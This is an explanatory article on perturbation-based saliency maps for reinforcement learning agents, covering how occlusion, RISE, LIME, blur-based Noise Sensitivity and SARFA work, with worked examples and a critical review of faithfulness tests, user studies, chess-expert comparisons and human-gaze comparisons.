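# Speed, settings and faithfulness of perturbation-based saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents

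## How a perturbation-based saliency map is made

A saliency map is a picture that scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it matters to the network's output. To make a perturbation-based saliency map, a program covers or blurs one part of the input at a time, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Researchers first made such maps for image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph, and later for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. For an agent that plays a video game, the input is the screen, and the map marks the places that affect the agent's choice of move or its estimate of how the game is going.

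The maps are easy to read but slow to make, because each one takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network. Their appearance depends on settings the researcher chooses. A map can also look convincing without showing what determines the agent's actions.

### The agent's input and output

Most of the relevant experiments use games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the basic agent for these games, the deep Q-network (DQN). An Atari screen measures 210 by 160 pixels in colour. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four frames to form one input, or state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that several frames together let the network infer motion; a single frame does not show where a ball is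 heading. One state is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

From these numbers the network computes one Q-value for every available action, all in a single forward pass, meaning one run from input to output. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes a given action in the current state. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, given state s and action a

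A fully trained agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Each Q-value mixes the quality of the situation with the merit of the action. The state-value is how good the agent takes the current situation to be, whatever it does next, and the advantage is what remains of the Q-value once the state-value is gone. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the state-value V(s) as the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, and the advantage as Q(s, a) − V(s). For an agent that always takes its best action this has an awkward result: V(s) equals the highest Q-value, so the advantage of the chosen action is always zero and there is nothing to map. Wang and colleagues also give a version that subtracts the plain average over all m actions:

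A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (1/m) · Σ Q(s, a′)

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) uses this version in its comparison of five saliency methods on four Atari games.

The two quantities can depend on different parts of the same screen. Wang and colleagues trained a network with separate internal streams for state-value and advantage on the racing game Enduro, and drew a saliency map for each. The state-value map highlighted the score and the road, particularly the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was faint on an open road but highlighted the car in front when it was close enough to hit.

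### The common recipe

The procedure is much the same whichever perturbation the researcher prefers.

1. Run the network on the intact input and note one output, usually the Q-value of the action that the agent would take.
2. Perturb a region of the input, for example by painting it black.
3. Run the network on the altered input.
4. Compare the new output with the old one and assign the difference to the region.
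5. Repeat with other regions until every pixel has a score, then rescale the scores and display them as colours over the screen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ball-and-paddle game has three actions and a screen divided into four regions. On the intact screen, the Q-values are 4 for "left", 5 for "stay" and 9 for "right". The agent moves right. The average Q-value is 6, so the advantage of "right" is 3.

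| Region covered | Q "left" | Q "stay" | Q "right" | Drop in Q of "right" | Drop in advantage of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 9 | – | – |
| Ball | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Paddle | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Score display | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Wall | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Five forward passes yield a map with 4 on the ball, 3 on the paddle, 2 on the score display and 0 on the wall. Covering the score display lowers all three Q-values by the same amount. The Q-value for "right" still exceeds the others by the same margin, so a map of the advantage would show 0 on the score display.

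Four regions make a very coarse map. Covering an 84 by 84 pixel screen takes 1,764 runs with non-overlapping 2 by 2 pixel patches and 7,056 runs with single pixels.

The method is popular mainly because it needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works on any type of network, including one whose internals the researcher cannot inspect. The two main alternatives require access to those internals. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in each pixel. Relevance propagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons until every pixel has a share.

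Huber and colleagues compared three general methods from image classification (Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE and LIME) with two that other researchers designed for agents (Noise Sensitivity and SARFA). Noise Sensitivity blurs small circles, and SARFA scores only the changes specific to one action.

### Occlusion Sensitivity

The oldest of these methods slides a patch across the image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether a classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. They moved a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one photograph, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the classifier's top label became "tennis ball" if a ball was still visible.

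Zeiler and Fergus gave few procedural details, and Huber and colleagues took a public software implementation as their reference. An n × n patch moves across the state and sets all the pixels beneath it to one colour. Each pixel λ under the patch then receives the score

S(λ) = 1 − q(I′)

where I′ is the altered input and q is the Q-value of the action under analysis. The 1 has no special meaning for Q-values, which can be far larger. It does no harm either, because the formula differs from the plain drop, q(I) − q(I′), by the same constant at every pixel, and that constant disappears when the researcher rescales the map.

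The settings are the size of the patch, the step by which it moves, the replacement colour and the choice between raw Q-values and Q-values after a softmax (a function that converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1). The colour matters because, as Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, a patch of constant colour removes information but also adds some through new edges and a new shade, so a grey square might make a classifier more confident that a picture shows an elephant. On Atari, black comes closer to simple deletion because most of the games have a nearly black background.

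### RISE

A sliding patch tests one place at a time and can miss cases where either of two objects would be enough for the network. RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, covers many places at once and relies on averaging to separate their effects. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make each mask from a small grid, 7 by 7 cells in their experiments. Each cell gets the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The program enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with smooth transitions between cells, and crops it at a random offset. It then multiplies the image by the mask, which darkens the places where the mask is near 0. With N masks M₁ to M_N, the score of a pixel is

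S(λ) = 1/(p · N) · Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) offers a simple reading of the formula: if the masks contained only zeros and ones, the score would be the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

Suppose that in the invented game the Q-value of "right" is the sum of 4 for a visible ball, 3 for the paddle and 2 for the score display. Suppose also that p = 0.5 and that there are four masks. The mask that keeps ball and paddle gives 7, score and wall give 2, ball and score give 6, and paddle and wall give 3. The RISE scores are then 6.5 for the ball, 5 for the paddle, 4 for the score display and 2.5 for the wall. All sixteen possible masks together would give 6.5, 6, 5.5 and 4.5. The four-mask scores are in the right order, but the gaps between them are too large, partly because the wall never shared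 a mask with the ball. The wall adds nothing to the Q-value but doesn't score zero even with every mask included, so only the differences within a RISE map are meaningful.

Real images have too many possible masks to try them all. The coarse grid reduces the number and avoids the erratic outputs that scattered single-pixel changes can cause. Petsiuk and colleagues still used 4,000 masks for one image classifier and 8,000 for another, numbers they chose by experiment. They acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation and that sampling sometimes leaves noise in the map.

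To use RISE, the researcher sets the number of masks, the grid size and p, and for agents again chooses between raw and softmax outputs. Reported values of p need some care because p in the formula is the chance that a cell stays visible, but Huber and colleagues, describing their search for good settings, call it the chance of covering a pixel.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses regions that follow the content of the picture instead of squares and grids. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a segmentation algorithm first groups similar-looking neighbouring pixels into "superpixels". The program then deletes random combinations of superpixels and runs the network on each altered picture. Ribeiro and colleagues painted the deleted superpixels grey, while Huber and colleagues set them to 0 (black).

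The result is a data set of N samples. Each sample z has a list z′ of zeros and ones that records which superpixels were present, together with the network's output f(z). LIME fits a linear model g(z′) = w · z′ to these data by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D is the distance between the altered picture and the original x. Samples closer to the original count for more, and σ controls how quickly a sample's influence falls as D grows. Each pixel's score is the fitted weight of the superpixel that contains it. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select at most K superpixels and fit weights only for those.

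In the invented game, the regions' effects add up, so LIME would recover the weights 4, 3, 2 and 0 exactly if all four regions were included. If the ball mattered only while the paddle was visible, no set of four weights could reproduce the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a network is highly non-linear even close to the original input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits its own samples and showing that figure to the user. Some behaviour also cannot be expressed by the presence or absence of superpixels. For example, a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture.

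LIME has the most settings. The researcher picks a segmentation algorithm and sets its parameters, which control the size and number of segments. The researcher also chooses the fill colour, the number of samples N, the width σ and the limit K.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map is faithful if the inputs it marks as important are the ones that drive the agent's output. Huber and colleagues call this fidelity. A map is plausible if it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two for language software and warned against conflating them, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

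A saliency map can easily look right to people without being faithful to the model. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects cows by the grass around them. A faithful map of that classifier marks the grass, although people would expect it to mark the cow. Comparing maps with outlines that people have drawn around objects therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Huber and colleagues raise a similar concern about user studies of agents, which might measure only how convincing the maps look.

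No one can observe a network's reasons directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different proxies can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

Even a perfectly faithful map shows only which inputs matter, not how the agent uses them. The ball's score of 4 in the invented game could come from an agent that predicts where the ball will land, or equally from one that moves right whenever the ball is in the lower half of the screen. The map also cannot separate the ball's position from its movement, because a patch hides the same spot in all four stacked frames.

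A perturbed frame may also lie outside the training distribution, the range of inputs the agent saw during training. For example, an ordinary game of Pac-Man never shows a grey square moving across the maze. The network still returns Q-values for such a frame, but nothing in its training ensures that they are accurate. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a fully perturbed screen than to the original.

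## Blurring Atari frames to see what an agent uses

Greydanus and colleagues developed Noise Sensitivity, the blur-based method in the benchmark, because the gradient maps researchers then used for agents were hard to read. They wanted to know what strategies strong Atari agents had learned and whether an agent could earn high scores for the wrong reasons.

Their agents, trained with A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), have two kinds of output, unlike the deep Q-network. The "actor" gives a probability for each action, and the "critic" estimates the state-value. At each step the network receives one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels, instead of the deep Q-network's stack of four, and keeps information about earlier frames in an internal memory.

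### The blur and the score

To perturb a frame I around the position (i, j), the program mixes the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I, σ_A) ⊙ M(i, j)

A(I, σ_A) is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur of width σ_A = 3. M(i, j) is a mask of weights between 0 and 1 that form a bell shape around (i, j), with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). If the mask peaks at 1, a pixel 5 pixels from the centre takes about 61% of its value from the blurred copy and a pixel 15 pixels away takes about 1%, so the blurred spot has no hard edge. The width of the blur is slightly ambiguous because Greydanus and colleagues describe the 3 as a variance in a 2017 workshop version, which would mean a standard deviation of only 1.7 pixels.

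The program runs the network on the altered frame and compares the outputs. For the actor it uses the logits, the raw numbers that the network computes for each action before a softmax turns them into probabilities. If u(a) is the logit of action a on the intact frame and u′(a) the logit on the blurred one, the scores are

S_actor(i, j) = ½ · Σ (u(a) − u′(a))², summed over all actions

S_critic(i, j) = ½ · (V − V′)²

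where V and V′ are the critic's estimates for the two frames. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blurring the ball changes three logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 1. The actor score at the ball is ½ · (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If the state-value falls from 3 to 1, the critic score is 2. It would also be 2 if the state-value rose from 3 to 5, because squaring removes the sign.

A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit by the same amount does not change the probabilities. If blurring the score display lowered all three logits by 1, the actor score there would be 1.5. The map would rank the score display above the ball, even though blurring it had no effect on the agent's choice of action. The actor score also sums over all actions, so the map is not specific to the chosen action.

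Greydanus and colleagues relate the blur score to gradient methods. An ordinary gradient can point towards a pattern of pixels that doesn't resemble anything in the game. The blur score approximates the gradient in only one direction, from the frame towards its locally blurred version. Greydanus and colleagues hypothesize that this restriction makes their maps easier to interpret.

### Which settings rested on appearance

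Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur to avoid the artificial edges of a grey square. They describe it as adding uncertainty about location. In Pong, it smears the ball over nearby pixels, so the network has less precise information about where the ball is. Another advantage, on the black background of an Atari game, is that a black area with nothing near it stays black and scores zero. But this also means the blur cannot detect whether an agent relies on a large space being empty.

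They scored only every fifth pixel in each direction to save computation, which reduced the number of blurred frames from 6,400 to 256. They then enlarged the coarse map to the size of the screen. The blurred spots overlap heavily at this spacing, so they cover the whole frame, but the map cannot separate objects only a few pixels apart.

| Choice | Original setting | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
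| Perturbation | Gaussian blur | A constant colour adds edges and colour |
| Width of the blur | 3 | None |
| Variance of the mask | 25 | None |
| Actor output | Logits | "Sharper" maps than with probabilities |
| Spacing | Every fifth pixel | Lower cost, and the maps were "good" |

Only the argument for the blur does not depend on how the finished maps look. The 2017 version calls the maps at the same spacing "acceptable" instead of "good", and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the favourable verdict. A better argument for using logits is that when an agent is almost certain of its action, a large change in the logits can leave the probabilities nearly the same. For example, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give the first action a probability of 0.9999, and logits of 6, 0 and 0 still give it 0.995. Greydanus and colleagues did not make this argument, and sharpness alone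 concerns only how plausible a map looks. According to *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, researchers often adjust settings by hand until the maps look reasonable, which does not guarantee that the maps match the agent's reasoning.

### Strategies read from the maps

With these settings, Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of agents that exceeded human baselines in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching ordinary video, they thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen before aiming at the top. But the saliency maps highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle before the shot, and only the ball after it. They concluded that the agent had memorised a precise series of moves that worked against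 this predictable opponent.

The map does not settle the matter, because the method blurs only the current frame and leaves the network's memory intact. The ball could score low because the memory already held its path. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters. In a preliminary test, they shrank the memory values by 1% and found the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle.

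They had firmer support in Ms. Pac-Man, where their agents played badly. The maps marked the corridors but not the ghosts, so they examined the rewards. They found, as they could check without the map, that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it and so had no direct penalty to learn from. They also used the maps to describe how the Breakout agent tunnels through the wall. Atrey, Clary and Jensen later tested claims of this kind by experiment in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for agents as primarily an exploratory tool, and uses relevance propagation as its main method.

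### The hint-pixel experiment

All these readings are hard to verify because nobody knew independently what the agents were using. Greydanus and colleagues therefore built agents for which they had good reason to know what was being used. In the 2017 version, they say they wanted to check in a more controlled setting whether the maps reflect what the agents pay attention to.

They started with a strong "expert" agent for each of the three games. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, with one position for each action, and marked only the position of the expert's most probable action. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames. They called these agents "overfit" because they could predict well by reading the hint and ignoring the game. They trained control agents in the same way but gave their hint pixels random values, so these agents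 had to learn from the game itself.

The researchers stopped training after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines on average. They could not tell the overfit agents from the control agents by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with the overfit agents' maps marking the hint pixels and the control agents' maps marking parts of the game.

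This is evidence of faithfulness because the training set-up determined the right answer, not someone's opinion of the map. The control agents strengthen the evidence because their frames also contained hint pixels. A method that marked anything conspicuous at the top of the screen would have marked those pixels for both kinds of agent.

The test was easy, though, and Greydanus and colleagues themselves call the example "contrived". The hint gave away the entire answer, always appeared in the same place and was well away from the moving objects. A method could pass and still rank the ball, the paddle and the bricks wrongly for an ordinary agent, whose decision may depend on several of them together. In some frames the overfit agents' maps marked the ball as well as the hint, and the experiment does not show whether those agents really used the ball. Greydanus and colleagues also judged the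 difference by eye. They did not report whether gradient maps or grey squares would have found the hint too, so the result does not show that blurring works better than either.

A more direct check would have been to scramble the hints after training and see whether the overfit agents' scores collapsed. Greydanus and colleagues do not report doing this, so the agents' reliance on the hints is a very plausible inference from how they learned, not a tested result.

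### What people learn from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues also surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University to see whether non-experts could use the maps. The students watched an overfit agent and a control agent play Breakout, first in plain videos and then in the same videos with saliency maps. After each pair of videos, they chose the agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
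|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students with the right answer rose from 11 to 18. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched plain videos twice, so some of the gain could come from a second viewing. The students' comments suggest that the maps were the main cause, because those who switched generally said that the overfit agent focused on "the green dots". Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said the overfit agent mainly used the ball, and afterwards 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels.

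The survey shows that people could read a map that was correct on its main point. It adds little to the evidence that the map was correct on that point. That evidence comes from how the agents were trained. If the maps had wrongly marked the ball for the overfit agent, the students would have had no way to tell.

Later studies found smaller benefits. In an experiment in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves about equally well from plain screenshots and from maps that scored whole objects. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger study of 124 participants with no background in AI. In a simple strategy game built for the study, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. The saliency method altered properties of objects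 instead of pixels, for example by removing a tank or turning an enemy into a friend. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars that split the agent's predicted reward into types, a third saw both and a control group saw neither.

At the end, participants described how the agent worked. Those who had seen saliency maps, with or without the bars, scored somewhat higher than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the maps had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Of the four groups, only the one that saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the control group. The maps may have helped with particular points, since 10 of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to dying had seen them.

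Participants also predicted the agent's next attack at 14 points in the game, before they saw the explanation for that decision. Accuracy varied greatly with the situation and did not improve with practice in any group. At three points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed people.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) found no significant benefit from saliency maps among 133 online participants. They used relevance propagation instead of perturbations, so the result concerns how people read saliency maps in general rather than the blur method. They trained three Pac-Man agents, one rewarded with the normal score, one rewarded only for eating power pills (which make the ghosts edible) and one given an added penalty for being caught. Participants watched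 short video summaries, picked the objects that mattered most to each agent and judged which agent in a pair would play better. Some summaries showed randomly chosen scenes, and others showed varied scenes in which the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than its second best. Half of the groups also saw saliency maps.

The choice of scenes significantly affected how well participants identified the important objects (p = 0.008 without maps and below 0.001 with them), but adding maps had no significant effect (p = 0.965 for random scenes and 0.514 for selected ones). Among participants who saw the selected scenes, those with maps described the agents' strategies slightly better, but this difference was also not significant (p = 0.088). Participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy.

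Widely spread highlights in the saliency maps came from an agent that had not yet learned what was important, but some participants in pilot studies took them as a sign of a good agent that considered more information.

Participants in this study could score poorly even if the saliency map they saw was faithful. Two of the researchers chose the correct answers based on what they knew of the training rewards, so if an agent earned reward only from power pills, the correct answer was that it depended on power pills. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not look directly at the objects it is rewarded for. A map that left the power pills unmarked might be unfaithful, or it might correctly show that the agent relied on something else, and the participants' scores can't be used to tell which.

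User studies can therefore show whether people understand a map and whether it helps them predict an agent's behavior or choose between agents. They can provide evidence about faithfulness only when the researchers already know what the agent uses, as with the hint pixels, and then the researchers can compare the map with the known cue directly.

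## SARFA and the question of which action a map explains

The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues adds up the changes across all of an agent's actions, so its maps can mark things that had no effect on the action the agent took. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) proposed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a score for one chosen action at a time. SARFA works with any perturbation. Puri and colleagues removed pieces one by one in chess and Go, and blurred Atari frames as Greydanus and colleagues did.

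### What earlier maps marked in a chess position

The main example in the SARFA paper is a position in which Stockfish, a very strong chess program, moves a white bishop to b6. The bishop traps Black's queen and a rook, and the move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen, on d1, is not involved in the plan.

Removing the white queen still changes the Q-value of every move, because White is much worse off without it. A map of the drop in the chosen move's Q-value therefore marks the queen, and so does a map of the state-value. Iyer and colleagues used the drop in Q-value in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, the 2018 paper that scored whole objects in Pac-Man.

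A black pawn on c6 causes a different problem. Removing it does not affect the value of moving the bishop to b6, but it makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive. The blur method's actor score marks the pawn because of this change alone.

Neither mark is an error if the question is what affects the agent's outputs. The queen does matter to how good the position is. Puri and colleagues object that the maps do not answer the narrower question of why the agent moved the bishop to b6.

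### Specificity and relevance

SARFA combines two quantities. Specificity is the fall in the softmax probability of the chosen action â when the state s becomes the perturbed state s′:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Δp is therefore zero when a perturbation lowers every Q-value by the same amount.

Relevance measures whether the perturbation left the other actions alone. The program takes a second softmax over all the actions except â, before and after the perturbation, and calls the results P_rem(s, a) and P_rem(s′, a). It compares them using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

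D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) · ln(P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)), summed over all actions except â

K = 1 / (1 + D)

D is zero when the other actions keep the same probabilities relative to one another, and has no upper limit. K therefore runs from 1 down towards 0. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low whenever either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In chess, removing a piece can make some moves illegal and others legal, so the program compares only moves that are legal in both positions. It never removes a king.

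The preprint of *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* prints K as the divergence D instead of 1/(1 + D). That would reverse K's meaning, because a perturbation that affected the other actions more would then have a higher K. The journal version gives the same formula as Puri and colleagues.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values 2, 1 and 0, so it takes the first. The table compares three invented perturbations.

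| Perturbation | New Q-values | Noise Sensitivity | Drop in first Q-value | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Perturbation A makes the situation look worse but leaves the agent's preference among the actions unchanged. Perturbation B removes the first action's lead over the second. Noise Sensitivity gives A three times the score of B, and the drop in the first Q-value is the same for both. Only SARFA scores B higher than A, as someone asking about the choice of action would want. With the preprint's version of K, B would score 0 and A's score would be undefined, because its numerator and denominator would both be zero.

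Changing the score display in a game is a natural example of perturbation A, because the score reflects a lot about how the game is going but a player does not need it to choose a move. Huber and colleagues report that none of the SARFA maps they examined for Pac-Man highlighted the score, while all the other methods frequently did. Their insertion tests showed a similar pattern, with SARFA doing best when they measured the advantage and Occlusion Sensitivity doing best when they measured the Q-value.

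Perturbation C resembles the pawn on c6, because it leaves the chosen action's Q-value unchanged and raises another action's. Puri and colleagues want such features to score low, yet C scores higher than B. The relevance term reduces C's score only from 0.59 to 0.48. Whether C should score low is also debatable. The feature it removes is the reason the agent did not take the third action, and someone who asks "why this move and not that one?" may want to see it.

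The order of B and C also depends on the scale of the Q-values. If all the Q-values in the example were ten times larger, the agent would act the same way, but B would score 0.67 and C 0.17. Larger Q-values make the softmax probabilities more extreme and the divergence larger. The scale comes from the rewards the researcher chose for training, or in chess from the units of the program's evaluation, so it is a hidden setting of SARFA in addition to the perturbation.

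When the agent is nearly certain of its action, SARFA barely registers even large changes in Q-values. If the best Q-value falls from 10 to 6 while the other two stay at 0, the SARFA score is about 0.01, compared with 8 for Noise Sensitivity. The formula also gives a negative score when a perturbation makes the chosen action more probable, although Puri and colleagues define saliency as between 0 and 1.

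Puri and colleagues show that the maps vary with the action. In one position, they drew a map for each of Stockfish's three best moves. Only the map for moving the queen to d4 marked the pawn on g7, which the queen protects from that square.

### Agreement with chess experts

Their evidence from Atari and Go consists of example pictures. For chess they also ran two experiments with people.

In the experiment on agreement, three experts with Elo chess ratings above 2200, roughly master level, marked the pieces that were important for playing the single correct move in each of 100 puzzles. A piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it. The researchers then checked how well each saliency method's scores separated the important pieces from the rest.

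SARFA reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92, meaning that if one piece marked by experts and one unmarked piece are picked at random, the map gives the marked piece the higher score about 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. SARFA did better than the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues, and better than either of its own two parts used alone. Combining the parts with a harmonic mean also worked better than using the ordinary average, the geometric mean or the minimum. The AUC stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a random piece that the experts had not marked, and also when they removed a piece that SARFA had scored as unimportant.

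Huber and colleagues point out that this experiment measures whether the maps coincide with human reasoning, not whether they match the agent's. For saliency maps in general, this is called a test of plausibility. *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), the web page that presents the puzzles, itself describes the experiment as comparing the maps with what experts pay attention to.

It arguably tests a little more than that. In a puzzle with one correct move, the rules of chess make some pieces necessary. If the plan fails without the knight, any accurate evaluation of the move must drop when the knight is removed. Stockfish evaluates most such positions accurately, so the pieces its evaluation depends on should overlap with those the experts consider important.

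But the argument depends on the agent being right, and people often want a saliency map because they suspect it isn't. Experts asked to mark the important parts of a Breakout screen would choose the ball and the paddle, so a map that correctly showed the hint pixels for one of Greydanus and colleagues' overfit agents would score poorly. Even a strong program can depend on something people overlook. Stockfish searches many continuations, and a pawn that decides the game ten moves later may affect its evaluation without appearing in an expert's explanation of the move.

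Puri and colleagues used Stockfish 10, a version that also did not learn by reinforcement. It combines search with a hand-designed evaluation of positions. They did draw maps for LeelaZero, a reinforcement learning agent, but only as an illustration.

Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, tested saliency methods without expert opinion by removing the piece that a method ranked highest or lowest and comparing how often the agent won. The result depends on how the agent plays, which is an advantage over expert marks. However, how often the agent wins is closer to the state-value than to the merit of a single move. In the bishop example, a SARFA map could correctly leave out the white queen and still do badly on such a test, because White wins less often without a queen.

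### Solving puzzles with the maps

In the other experiment, 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. Puri and colleagues wrote their own version of Iyer and colleagues' method for the comparison.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
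| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Compared with no map, SARFA maps raised the share of solved puzzles by about 16 percentage points, while both other methods made players worse. Puri and colleagues observed that the blur method's maps often confused people by marking several pieces unrelated to the solution.

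Puri and colleagues report some details inconsistently. They call the maps of Iyer and colleagues "marginally better" than none, but in their table players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with those maps as without any. In the introduction, they claim that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% compared with existing approaches. Neither figure follows from the table, where SARFA's advantage over the maps of Greydanus and colleagues is about 32 percentage points in accuracy and 6% in time. Puri and colleagues also name two different websites as the source of the puzzles, give no significance test, and do not state how many attempts each percentage is based on.

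Neither experiment appears to have a published replication. The closest follow-up is a thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, which adapted LIME to chess and reports results comparable to those of the best existing methods on 102 puzzles. The adapted method moves pieces as well as removing them, so it can also score the king.

Even if the numbers are right, the maps could have helped the players without being faithful to Stockfish. They explained the move that Stockfish chose, which in a puzzle is normally the solution, so a map that marked the pieces in the winning plan gave players a hint. A chess teacher could draw an equally helpful map without running Stockfish. The hint may also explain why the benefit was so much larger than in the studies where people had to predict an agent's behaviour or judge its strategy.

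### Comparing agents' maps with human gaze

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used eye movements instead of marked pieces, comparing saliency maps of Atari agents with where expert players looked. They trained agents on six games with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and made the maps with the blur method.

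The gaze data came from people who played the games almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look properly. Agents get into situations that experts avoid, so the researchers trained a separate network to predict where a person would look in any frame. They took 100 frames per game from a trained agent's play and calculated the correlation between the agent's map and the predicted gaze, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

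| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Untrained agent and predicted gaze | 0.170 |
| Trained agent and predicted gaze | 0.320 |
| Predicted gaze and recorded gaze | 0.562 |
| Two agents trained from different random starts | 0.924 |

Agents' maps became more like human gaze during training, and this similarity rose with the game score (an average correlation of 0.813). The high correlation is limited evidence of a link, because two quantities that both increase over training will correlate even if neither affects the other. The maps' similarity to a map of movement on the screen correlated less strongly with the score (0.404). Guo and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.631 between game score and the maps' similarity to human gaze across finished agents trained with other algorithms.

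More than half of the trained agents' agreement with human gaze was present before training. An untrained network responds to conspicuous objects, which people also tend to look at. The trained agents also resembled one another far more than they resembled people, so a map could differ considerably from human gaze and still be typical for that kind of agent.

Guo and colleagues used the comparison to diagnose mistakes. They collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life in each of five games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary play, and the researchers concluded that the agent had failed to pick out the relevant objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze, so the researchers concluded that the agent had found the right objects but made the wrong decision.

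This reasoning assumes that the maps are faithful and attributes any mismatch with people to the agent, whereas the comparison with chess experts assumes that the agent is sound and attributes any mismatch to the map. A low correlation alone cannot show whether the agent or the map is at fault.

Eye movements don't show everything a player uses. For example, a player can remember the number of remaining lives without looking at it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, so they added a second measure that penalises a map mainly for missing what people look at, and much less for marking additional areas.

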